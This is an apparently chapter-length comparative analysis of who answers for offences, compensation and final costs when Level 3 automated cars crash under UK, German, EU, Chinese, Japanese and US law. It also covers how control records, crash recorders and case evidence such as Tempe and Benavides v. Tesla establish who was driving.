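The map for the lane closure assigned liability according to what each person or company could do. Lawmakers have often assigned it differently. They also separate three questions that people tend to combine after a crash: who answers for the traffic offence, who compensates the victim, and who bears the final cost.

Suppose the Level 3 car issues its takeover request too late, runs through the cones and injures a road worker while the person in the driving seat is still looking up from the film. The police need to know whom to fine or prosecute, and the worker needs money for treatment and lost wages. Whoever pays the worker may then try to recover the money from someone else, most likely the car's maker. A law can protect the user from prosecution and still require the user's insurer to pay.

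### United Kingdom: immunity until the transition period ends

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government may authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without someone watching the car or the road so they can intervene immediately. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for making sure it still meets that test. The company, which need not be the manufacturer, must be of good repute and financial standing, and a public register records its name.

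The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" when the system is engaged. Section 47 gives them immunity from any offence that arises from the way the car is driven, so they would not answer for speeding or for driving into the cones. The immunity does not cover their own condition or qualifications, so the police can still prosecute a user who is drunk or has no licence. It also does not cover unpaid tolls or walking away from a car that has stopped illegally.

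The immunity lasts through the "transition period", the time the user has to take over after the car issues a transition demand. The Act does not set this period in seconds, but regulations must aim to make it long enough for the user to prepare and take control. They must also aim to ensure that anyone who might legally be in charge, including a disabled person, can perceive the demand. During the period, the car must keep driving safely and legally. It must also signal when the period ends and deal safely with the user's failure to respond.

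A user who has still not taken over by then can be prosecuted like a driver, but section 48(2) keeps them immune if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the missed handover. Someone who ignores the demand might therefore have to answer for the stop if the car stops properly in its lane, but not for a collision if it drives on into the cones. If the user is not immune, section 49 requires a court to judge them as a driver who behaved as they actually did, here by sitting still and watching a film, and not as one who did whatever the car did.

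The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also gives the user immunity if something the car did before the handover leads to an offence after it, unless the user's own driving fell below that of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. This immunity serves much the same purpose as the protected period that Koopman and Widen proposed, but it has no fixed length.

The user has to prove that they were in charge and that the transition period had not ended. To rely on the exception for unsafe behaviour by the car, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

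A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament describes legal responsibilities as shifting to the authorised self-driving entity while the car drives itself. That is true in a limited sense, because the company does not stand trial in the user's place if the car drives carelessly. Instead, the car has committed a "traffic infraction", which allows the government to vary, suspend or withdraw its authorisation, and the company can also face financial penalties. Suspending the authorisation of a popular model would hurt its maker far more than a driver's fine would.

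If a vehicle needs nobody in charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is a new offence that carries up to two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. Another new offence covers interfering with the road. Someone who dangerously moves traffic cones and so causes an automated car to commit an infraction that kills or seriously injures someone faces up to 14 years in prison in England and Wales.

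A separate, earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, decides who compensates the road worker. It makes the car's insurer pay first and lets the insurer claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The manufacturer bears the final cost only if the insurer can establish a claim against it.

Most of the scheme is not yet in operation. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles, and consultation on the draft closed only on 9 September 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), permits for automated taxi and bus services became available on 15 May. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a vehicle to UK users unless the government has authorised or listed it as able to drive itself.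 CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the expected date for full implementation as the second half of 2027.

The rules on handovers are among the least settled. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* leaves the rules on returning control to the user to the wider framework. TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched* reports that the government planned a further consultation on that framework in the second half of 2026. Section 47 protects nobody until the first authorisation, so a person who watches a film at the wheel on a British motorway is committing an offence as an ordinary driver.

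### Germany: the user is still the driver

Under section 1a of Germany's Road Traffic Act, anyone who activates a highly or fully automated driving function and uses it to control the car is its driver, even though they are not steering. These functions correspond roughly to Level 3, and German law allows drivers to look away from the road while using them. Section 1a also requires the system to give the driver enough time when it requests a takeover.

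Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic and the controls, provided they remain alert enough to take over. They must do so without delay after a takeover request, or when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold.

The German term for "without delay", *unverzüglich*, usually means without culpable delay, so a driver who needs six seconds to understand the scene has not necessarily broken the rule. The reference to obvious circumstances is harder to apply. Flashing lights above the cones are obvious to anyone looking through the windscreen, but the same section allows the driver not to look. A court would probably limit the duty to things that a person absorbed in a film would notice anyway, such as a burst tyre or other drivers sounding their horns.

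A driver can be fined or convicted only for intentional or negligent conduct. Someone who used the system as intended, stayed awake and received a late request to take over has probably not been negligent, so it is possible that nobody answers for the offence.

The road worker does not have to wait for an answer to that. Under section 7, the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries that the vehicle causes while operating, whether or not anyone was at fault. Only *force majeure*, such as an extraordinary natural event, excuses the keeper. The driver is also liable under section 18 unless they prove that they were not at fault. The Act caps both forms of liability. When an automated function caused the damage, the caps double to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property.

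The keeper must therefore compensate the victim, as the insurer must in Britain, although in practice the keeper's own insurer pays. This arrangement is generous to victims but odd for keepers, who are liable for mistakes in software they cannot inspect. Its fairness depends on how easily their insurers can recover the money from the manufacturer.

### The European Union makes defects easier to prove

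That recovery is about to become easier. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Earlier cars remain under the old rules, so if two cars of the same model hit the same cones a year from now, their victims could have different rights because one car reached the market a few weeks later. Member states have to write the directive into national law, so a German court will apply a German statute.

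Under both sets of rules, manufacturers are liable for defects even without proof of fault. The new directive makes clear that software is a product. It also extends the manufacturer's liability to defects that arise after the sale from software updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the updates are within the manufacturer's control.

The injured worker still has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. That is hard when the evidence sits on the manufacturer's servers, and the directive helps in several ways:

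- Once the worker has presented enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
- The court presumes that the car was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
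- If the car was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If the case is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the worker need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. But the presumption about mandatory requirements lets the worker rely on the fixed timings in UN Regulation No. 157. If the car failed to strengthen its warning within four seconds, for example, it probably broke a rule meant to prevent this kind of crash, and the manufacturer would start the case at a disadvantage. A vague performance goal is less useful to the worker, because the parties first have to argue about whether the car met it.

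The user's mistakes do not reduce what the manufacturer owes the worker, but they can reduce what it owes the user if the user is also hurt. An insurer that has paid the worker can take over the worker's claim and use the same presumptions, so the directive affects who bears the final cost as well as the worker's compensation. The directive does not cover fines or damage to the defective car itself. In most countries, the manufacturer is also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For software that has learned from examples, lawyers will probably argue over whether "the defect" means the general tendency to make mistakes or the particular mistake with the cones.

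### China: a rule on offences that people read as a rule on crashes

On 25 August 2026, the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress gave a first reading to a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on automated vehicles. Under the draft, the manufacturer or importer must answer for a traffic violation that occurs while automated driving is active, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A company that believes the violation was unrelated to the automated function must prove it, according to the unofficial *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*. The ordinary rules still apply to cars that have only driver assistance and to automated cars with the function switched off.

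This article, number 97, concerns violations such as running a red light. Compensation comes under Article 91 in the unofficial translation, *Draft Revision*. Compulsory insurance pays first, and drivers of motor vehicles share any remaining losses according to fault. If a car injures a pedestrian who has done nothing wrong, the "motor vehicle party" pays, but no more than 10% if that party is not at fault. The draft's definitions do not specify whether this party is the owner, the user or the manufacturer when a machine was driving.

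Press reports often merge responsibility for traffic violations with responsibility for accidents. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, asks who is responsible when "a traffic violation or crash occurs". Cui Dongshu, who heads a Chinese passenger-car association, told 武 that the draft would provide a basis for determining responsibility for accidents. He may be right in practice, since a finding that the manufacturer is responsible for a red-light violation would be useful evidence for a person the car then hit, but it would not by itself oblige the company to pay them. Rules for pilot schemes, issued in late 2023, went further on accidents. 武 reports that they made the organisation using the vehicle mainly responsible and required at least 5 million yuan of liability insurance for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles.

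The draft also doesn't specify what answering for a violation will involve. A driver can lose licence points, for example, but a carmaker has no driving licence. Article 103 leaves the details to later measures by the police ministry. The draft is not yet law. A *Legal Daily* discussion published on 20 November still referred only to the first reading, and the text leaves the starting date blank.

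Chinese courts already have guidance on compensation. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on disputes involving AI (2026, No. 10). In the *Legal Daily* discussion, *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026), the lawyer Tian Yongwei sets out its four layers:

1. The ordinary rules of the Civil Code and the traffic law apply to crashes, whether the car was driving itself or assisting a driver.
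2. If a defect in the car caused the crash, the victim can claim from the manufacturer or seller without proving that the company was careless.
3. If a car has driver assistance, and a defect and the driver's fault together caused the harm, the victim can claim from both.
4. If a company misled buyers about what the system could do, they can claim from it. Where the advertising amounts to fraud, they can recover the price plus three times as much again.

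The third layer makes each party responsible only for its own share. Suppose a victim has lost 1 million yuan beyond what insurance covers, and the court assigns 70% to the manufacturer and 30% to the driver, who can pay only 100,000. The victim receives 800,000 yuan. Under the European directive, the manufacturer would owe the full million and would have to recover the driver's share itself, so the difference matters most to people injured by drivers with little money.

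As Tian describes it, the third layer covers cars with driver assistance and does not mention a Level 3 user who misses a takeover request. Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026), which reports on the opinion, draws no such distinction. A court could reach the same result through the ordinary rules in the first layer, but it would have to decide for itself how much fault to assign to a slow response.

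At Level 2, the driver clearly gets the fines and points for an offence, even if the system ran the red light, as Tian Zhipeng, a former Beijing prosecutor, points out in the same discussion. In February, the Supreme People's Court had already published guiding cases confirming that drivers remain fully responsible for safety after switching on driver assistance, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026).

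### Japan: the operator pays unless the car was sound

Since 2020, Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed a Level 3 user to look at a screen if they can take over promptly when necessary. The user is still the driver and can be held responsible for an offence if they fail to take over promptly.

A 1955 act governs compensation for deaths and injuries. It makes the person who runs the car for their own benefit, usually the owner, liable unless they can prove that they and the driver took due care, that the victim or somebody else was at fault, and that the car had no structural defect or malfunction. An owner can hardly prove the last point when the car's software steered it into the cones, so the worker gets paid. In 2018, a panel set up by the transport ministry recommended keeping this arrangement for Levels 3 and 4 while making it easier for insurers to recover money from manufacturers.

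Japan's product liability law covers only tangible goods, which limits whom an insurer can recover its payout from. Under that law, the insurer can claim against the maker of a car with faulty software, but not against a company that supplied only the software. Japan may be preparing to close this gap. A video caption of 5 December 2026, 人间百味集's *车主开辅助驾驶倒头大睡，日本拟将自动驾驶责任延伸至软件与AI开发方*, mentions a plan to extend liability to developers of software and AI. It names no ministry, bill or date, so it is very weak evidence.

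### United States: fifty definitions of a driver

Each American state decides who counts as the operator of an automated vehicle. In California, it is the person in the driving seat, or whoever engaged the system if the seat is empty. In Florida, it is the ADS, when engaged. A 2017 Texas law made the ADS's owner the operator, but only for the purposes of traffic law. A person watching a film in the driving seat could therefore get a ticket in California for an offence that would not be theirs in Florida. Treating the ADS as the operator does not settle who should be fined.

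Compensation comes mostly through ordinary negligence and product liability law. The road worker can sue the user for carelessness and the manufacturer for a defective design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning. To prove a defective design in many courts, the worker must show that a reasonable alternative, such as a longer-range sensor or an earlier reduction in speed, would have reduced the danger. Both sides need expert witnesses to argue this, and Widen and Koopman's "computer driver" was meant to spare victims that expense.

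Congress has not replaced this patchwork. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill on automated vehicles, the SELF DRIVE Act, but the Senate never did. A new bill of the same name came before a House committee in early 2026. Federal safety law has so far left compensation largely to the states, and a company that meets a federal safety standard can still be liable under a state's common law.

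### What manufacturers have promised

Some carmakers have offered to take responsibility themselves. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes made a similar commitment for its Level 3 system. In 2025, the Chinese manufacturer BYD promised to cover losses caused by its automated parking function in China.

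These promises concern money. A company cannot take on a user's criminal conviction, and a police force does not have to accept its offer to pay a fine. Product liability law already makes the company pay for harm caused by defects, so a promise adds something if the company will also pay when nobody can prove a defect, and will not argue that the user should have reacted sooner.

The owner and the owner's insurer gain most from a carmaker's promise to pay for crashes. An injured road worker usually has no contract with the carmaker and may be unable to enforce a promise made in a press release, though in most countries an insurer will pay them anyway. A company can also attach conditions or stop selling the product, as Mercedes did in 2026. Promises are still useful evidence of a manufacturer's confidence in its system. One that will pay for crashes in automated parking but not on city streets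 probably trusts its system more in parking.

### Is "system on, maker liable" good enough?

A much simpler rule would make the manufacturer liable for everything that happens while the system is on. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, supports the underlying principle that no responsibility should pass to the user while an automated system is driving. The rule is easy to remember, and it is close to what the Chinese draft would do for an ordinary offence by a car in good order.

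The rule's biggest weakness is how it handles late requests to take over. If the car hands over a second before hitting traffic cones, the system is off at the moment of impact, and the rule, read literally, makes the user responsible. The offence rule in the Chinese draft has this problem because it applies only while the function is active. British law avoids it because the test is whether the offence resulted from something the car did before the handover. A German court can reach a similar result by finding that the driver was not negligent.

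Misuse calls for different answers to the three questions. A user who fools the attention monitor with a weight on the steering wheel and goes to sleep should still be penalized, even though the system was on. The road worker has done nothing wrong and should receive the same compensation as after any other crash. The user should bear some of the final cost, and how much should depend on how predictable the misuse was. Every manufacturer knows that people fall asleep, so a car that lets a sleeping user travel on for miles is arguably defective. Fewer would expect an owner to rewrite the software. Under the Chinese draft, police can order the owner to restore an altered system, and can have the car scrapped if that is impossible.

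Poor maintenance can turn a correct stop into a crash. If worn tyres on a wet road limit braking to 3 m/s² instead of 4, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs 129 metres to stop instead of 96. If the closure is also 50 metres nearer than the map shows, the car in the earlier specification has only 96 metres left when it begins to brake, and it reaches the cones at about 50 km/h. The system is on and does everything its maker intended. In Britain, the user commits an offence if it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user, when switching the system on, that the car's condition made it dangerous. The Chinese draft lets the manufacturer try to prove that a violation was unrelated to the automated function. Under the European directive, a manufacturer is not responsible for a missing safety update if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it.

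Lawmakers disagree most about use outside the operational design domain. The Chinese draft requires the manufacturer to prevent the function from being activated there. In Britain, a user who switches the system on in the wrong place loses immunity only if somebody deliberately interfered with the car to make that possible and the user knew. German law places more responsibility on the user, who may use the system only as intended and must take over once it is obvious that the conditions for using it no longer hold. The Chinese and British approach is better for conditions that a car can check, such as road type or speed, because people are poor at remembering a list of limits and a manufacturer can easily enforce one in software. The German duty makes more sense for problems that the car cannot detect but anybody in it would feel.

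A workable version of the rule would make the manufacturer responsible for how the car drives while the system is on, and afterwards for the consequences of a late handover. The manufacturer could pass some or all of the final cost to a user or owner if it proved deliberate interference, obvious neglect or a refusal to respond. The victim would be paid either way. No country has adopted exactly this rule, though the British scheme comes closest on offences and the European directive on compensation.

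### The lane closure under five laws

The first three columns of answers apply to the crash described at the start, in which the takeover request came late, the system was still on, and a road worker was injured. The last column applies to a variation in which the car gives a full ten seconds' warning, the user ignores it, and the car stops in its lane as designed, where another vehicle runs into it.

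| Law | Who answers for the offence? | Who compensates the worker? | Who probably bears the final cost? | If the user ignored a full warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | Nobody as driver; the authorised self-driving entity faces regulatory penalties | The car's insurer | The manufacturer, if the insurer can prove a defect | The user loses immunity once the transition period ends |
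| Germany, with the EU directive for cars marketed from 9 December 2026 | The user, but only if negligent, which is unlikely here | The keeper, through an insurer; the manufacturer too if the car was defective | The manufacturer, with presumptions to help the insurer's claim | The user has probably broken the duty to take over without delay |
| China, under the court opinion and, if enacted, the draft law | The manufacturer or importer | Compulsory insurance, then the "motor vehicle party"; the manufacturer or seller if the car was defective | The manufacturer, if the car was defective | The manufacturer still answers for violations by the car, but a court could find the user partly at fault for the crash |
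| Japan | The user, if they failed in their duty to be ready | The person who runs the car, usually the owner, through an insurer | The manufacturer, if the insurer can prove a defect | The user may answer for an offence and bear part of the cost |
| United States | The person in the seat in California; the ADS in Florida | The user if negligent, the manufacturer if the car was defective | Whoever loses the lawsuit or agrees to settle | The user is much more likely to be found negligent |

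## How do investigators and courts establish who was in control?

Under all five laws, the answer in the lane closure example depends on facts such as when the takeover request came and whether the system was still on. Witnesses are unlikely to know these facts, because the person in the driving seat was watching a film and the road worker saw only a car coming. Investigators therefore rely on the control record, the car's time-stamped log of who or what was driving.

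### What a control record has to hold

| Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| System state | Whether the ADS, driver assistance or a human alone was driving at each moment |
| Takeover requests, with their causes | Whether the car asked for help, why, and how early |
| User's response | Whether the person touched the controls, looked up or left the seat |
| Reason for disengagement | Whether the user overrode the system, answered a request, or lost the system to a fault |
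| Start of the fallback | Whether the car began to stop when it should have |
| Software version | Which software to test, and whether the owner had installed an update |
| Synchronised time | The order of events, including those that only a camera or another car captured |

A record that a self-driving system was on can mislead investigators if they have no other data. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), killing a woman inside. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on, according to Fortune (2026). The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that he had engaged it. But data from the car indicate that he overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. A log that recorded only whether the system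 was on would have supported his account. Even the fuller data show only how the pedal moved, and the Board has not yet determined the cause of the crash.

A crash recorder, or event data recorder, stores speeds, braking and impact forces for a few seconds around a crash. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a study for the British government, Chen and Hynd (2025) point out that it typically records only crashes severe enough to set off the airbags. It may therefore not record a collision with a pedestrian. The European rule on these recorders, as published by EUR-Lex, also leaves out the date, time, location and any information about the driver. An investigator can learn from such a recorder how hard a car braked without learning whether a human or the ADS was braking.

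Chen and Hynd also suggest that a record showing the ADS in control would establish that the manufacturer, or in Britain the authorised self-driving entity, was legally liable. That goes too far, since the British insurer pays the victim first and then has to prove its claim against the company. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group responsible for the recording rules decided that liability was a secondary use of the record, and that its main purposes were to monitor safety and identify when the ADS was driving.

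### What the rules require

Regulation No. 157 requires the car to log whenever the system switches on or off, issues a takeover request, begins an automatic stop, suffers a severe failure or detects a collision. The entry for a switch-off or a request includes the reason, so an investigator can tell whether the driver pulled on the wheel or pressed the off button. The car must also log any occasion on which it reduced the effect of the driver's input. Each entry carries the date, the time and the software version. The amended text added entries on lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation does not require a continuous record of where the driver was looking, which the parties will often dispute.

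The two UN texts of June 2026 extend this to automated driving in general, although Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Every vehicle must have a data storage system, according to UN News. The drafters' guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists two kinds of data. The first is time-stamped entries for events such as activation, leaving the operational design domain and starting a fallback. The second is a continuous series of measurements, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information, which the vehicle stores when something like a collision triggers the recorder.

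Late amendments to the global technical regulation and Regulation No. 185 made visual images mandatory, from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs lists both changes). Images could show whether the cones stood where the map placed them. Images from after the event could also show a car moving off again, as the Cruise taxi did in San Francisco.

Seven seconds of images before a crash may not be enough to settle a dispute over a takeover. If the car hits something ten seconds after requesting one, the images start three seconds after the request and don't show the road as it was when the request came. In May 2026, Britain's transport department gave the UN group an example from an NTSB investigation, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The first alert lasted five seconds and the second eight, before a third told the driver to put their hands on the wheel.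 If a car crashed at that point, the images would miss the first alert entirely.

Recording the images also depends on the vehicle detecting the event. In March the group was still debating whether and how to record near misses, and in February it had not agreed on fire-resistant storage. More sensitive triggers can fill a recorder's memory with hard stops that were not crashes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises a warning from carmakers and suppliers that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash in a lorry.

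Germany adopted its own rule earlier, in 2017. Section 63a of the Road Traffic Act, as enacted that year, requires the car to store its satellite position and the time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system requests a takeover, or a technical fault occurs. The holder of the data must delete them after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The section does not require the car to record the software version or what the driver did between the request and the takeover. Section 63a may have been reworded since, because the text of the Act published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz now contains a reworded section 1a.

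In the United States, by contrast, a standing order from NHTSA requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes but does not require vehicles to record anything. In May 2026, the agency sought approval to continue the order unchanged for three years (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, but not for Level 2, they must also report within five days if a vehicle needed towing, and report many lesser crashes monthly. The order does not cover near misses. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year.

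The order covers a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA explains that this window allows for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are unsure which mode the car is in. Koopman recommended the same window to Congress so that switching the system off at the last moment would not hide a crash.

### Tempe: a human at the wheel for 0.02 seconds

The Uber crash in Tempe on 18 March 2018 shows the importance of how far back investigators look. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night when the test car hit her. In its final report, from November 2019, the NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct the last six seconds before impact.

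| Time from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s before | The car detects Herzberg, but the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s before | The software keeps changing its classification and never predicts her path correctly |
| 1.2 s before | The software recognises an imminent collision and holds back its response for one second |
| 0.2 s before | An alarm sounds and the car starts to slow |
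| 0.02 s before | The safety driver takes the wheel, which switches the system off |
| 0.7 s after | The safety driver brakes |

A human was in control at the moment of impact, but had been for only about 35 centimetres of road. A log of that moment alone would have completely supported the company, but the earlier entries show why relying on it would have been absurd.

Those entries do not clear the safety driver either. Video from inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down, and investigators concluded that her phone had distracted her. The Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and weak supervision of test drivers, and found that Arizona had not supervised the testing adequately.

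The criminal cases reflected only the first of those findings. In March 2019, the prosecutor in Yavapai County, Arizona, saw no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. By then, detailed evidence about the software was public. Uber avoided prosecution because of the prosecutor's view of criminal liability, which a better record of who was in control would not have changed.

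Investigators and courts also use evidence for different purposes. The NTSB looks for ways to prevent future crashes, and American law bars parties from using the Board's reports in a claim for damages. Victims therefore need access to the underlying data, even after an excellent public investigation.

### A two-second error at the lane closure

Suppose a contractor has set out cones 174 metres before the position shown on an approaching car's map. The car issues its takeover request 424 metres before the mapped position, as specified, which is only 250 metres before the cones. Its sensors miss the cones, and it clips a road worker at 100 km/h. The impact is too light for the car to register, so the time of impact comes from a camera on a works lorry.

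| Time | Source | Event | Distance to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05:31 | Control record | ADS on; software version logged | – |
| 14:32:00 | Control record | Takeover request for a lane closure on the map | 250 m |
| 14:32:04 | Control record | Stronger warning | 139 m |
| 14:32:08 | Control record | ADS off; user held the wheel and looked ahead | 28 m |
| 14:32:09 | Lorry's camera | Car hits the worker | 0 m |

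On this evidence, the user had been driving for one second when the impact occurred. But if the camera's clock is two seconds slow, it will record the impact at 14:32:07, one second before the takeover, and an investigator who relies on that time will conclude that the ADS was driving. Under the Chinese draft, that conclusion could determine whether the manufacturer or the user is held responsible for an offence.

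Regulation No. 157 accepts timestamps in the car's log that are accurate to within one second. If a camera's clock is also accurate only to within one second, the two clocks can differ by up to two seconds without either being faulty. The regulation requires the log to preserve the order of its entries, but this does not help establish when an event happened if the car did not detect it.

Investigators can check the timing against the car's position. A car at 100 km/h covers 56 metres in two seconds, far more than the usual error in satellite positioning. If the control record also stores where the takeover happened, as section 63a requires, the investigator can see that it happened 28 metres before the car reached the worker. Going by the slow clock, it would have happened 28 metres past the worker. If the record doesn't include the location, the investigator can look for an event that both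 devices captured, such as the car's brake lights coming on.

The legal rule also affects how precise the timing evidence must be. A rule that depends on whether the system was on at the instant of impact requires far more exact clocks than one that protects the user for a period after a takeover request.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The next dispute was about whether the evidence existed. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h), according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured.

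The car sent Tesla crash data, including video, within minutes of the crash. Tesla later told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data. They hired a forensic expert who recovered it from the car's computer, and they told the jury that Tesla had hidden or lost key evidence. Tesla replied that it had made a mistake and honestly had not thought the evidence was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Even if that is true, a system is poor if victims can see the evidence only when they can afford an expert to recover it.

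Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. In August 2025, the federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to CBT News. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

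Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the man using it was the driver throughout, and the jury evidently gave him most of the blame. The jury could still hold Tesla responsible because the claim concerned the car's design and the company's warnings. Proof of who was in control is therefore less decisive in a product liability case than in a prosecution for bad driving.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which has asked the Eleventh Circuit to vacate the verdict, listed Tesla's appeal there as still pending. Another business ally, the Washington Legal Foundation, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury blamed the driver more. iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*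 (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

### The driver in the passenger seat

A control record can also be wrong about the human. The *Legal Daily* discussion describes China's guiding case 271, in which a man the court identifies only as Wang drove away from his housing compound at about 1.15 a.m. on 13 September 2025 after drinking. He switched on Level 2 driver assistance, moved to the passenger seat and went to sleep. At 1.37 the car stopped near his destination, blocking the road, and passers-by called the police.

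Wang had fitted a device that defeats the car's monitoring. According to the discussion, such devices use a weight and imitate the tiny electrical signal of a human hand. The car's log might therefore have shown an attentive driver holding the wheel for the whole journey, so the people who found him asleep were a more reliable source of evidence.

The court convicted Wang of dangerous driving, sentenced him to a month and 15 days' detention and fined him 4,000 yuan. It held that driver assistance cannot replace the driver, so a person who activates it still performs the driving task and remains responsible for safety. The court regarded Wang's move to another seat as a way of driving badly that did not end his role as driver. This is surely right for Level 2, because otherwise drivers could strengthen their defence by behaving more recklessly.

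### Who should hold the record?

The manufacturer usually has the fullest data and the staff who can interpret them, but it may also be the defendant. Its account may still be accurate. Tesla published its reading of the Katy data four days after the crash, according to Covering Katy, and the NTSB's preliminary report supported it about three weeks later. Until then, the public had only the company's account. But a company's report can also leave out important facts. Cruise's 2023 report to NHTSA omitted that its taxi had dragged the injured woman, and in 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

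Rules on access to data help only if people can retrieve the data. Draft UNECE guidance would require data stored in the car or elsewhere to be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard. The car's display would show when the feature had been switched on and off, though data protection rules could restrict access to the exact times. The display would help a police officer at the roadside, but without exact times it could not settle a dispute over who was in control at a particular second.

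Under section 63a, the car's keeper must arrange for third parties, such as an injured road worker or an insurer, to receive the data if they need them for a claim over the accident. EU law now also lets courts order disclosure by manufacturers. According to the *Legal Daily* discussion, the Beijing Financial Court published a paper with Chinese regulators and insurers in October 2026, which identifies the rules for proving facts with vehicle data as one of three main problems in insurance disputes over connected cars.

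Privacy is a reason to limit what these people can see. A log of where and when every handover happened can show where someone lives and when they travel, and the images may include bystanders. Kleemann and Arzt (2023) examine several possible legal grounds for processing such data in Germany, including consent, contract and legal duty. Consent is a weak basis for a safety record because an owner could withdraw it when the record became inconvenient. It would be better to require a small record by law, delete it on a fixed schedule, and release only the minutes around a crash.

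Under independent custody, somebody with no stake in the result would hold a copy of the evidence. The main argument for this is that a party to a dispute should not be able to lose, delay or edit the evidence, or select the favourable parts. Independent custody would also protect an honest manufacturer from suspicion of doing so.

CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, objects to excessive recording. Its *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns of higher storage costs and more complicated vehicles. It adds that a central archive would attract hackers and might duplicate data that the manufacturer needs anyway to find and fix faults. NHTSA has declined to require independent verification of crash reports, arguing that checking would delay them and add to the burden, and that it can investigate further when necessary.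 It also considers technical measures such as "cryptographic audit ledgers" to be outside the scope of a reporting order.

A cheaper design would meet most of these objections. The car could calculate a digital fingerprint of each new entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and send only the fingerprint to an independent body. The data would stay in the car or with the manufacturer. A common type of fingerprint is 32 bytes long, so a million cars each sending 100 a day would produce 3.2 gigabytes a day, about the size of one high-definition film. If each fingerprint depended on the one before, deleting an entry would leave a visible break. After a crash, the car would send the independent body a full copy of the data from the relevant minutes, which the police, the victim and the insurers could request on equal terms.

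Fingerprints only prove that nobody has changed the data since the car logged it. They would not have exposed Wang's device or corrected the clock on the works lorry. To find such problems, investigators still need evidence from outside the car and somebody other than the manufacturer who can interpret the log.

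## Do clear rules make disputes cheaper?

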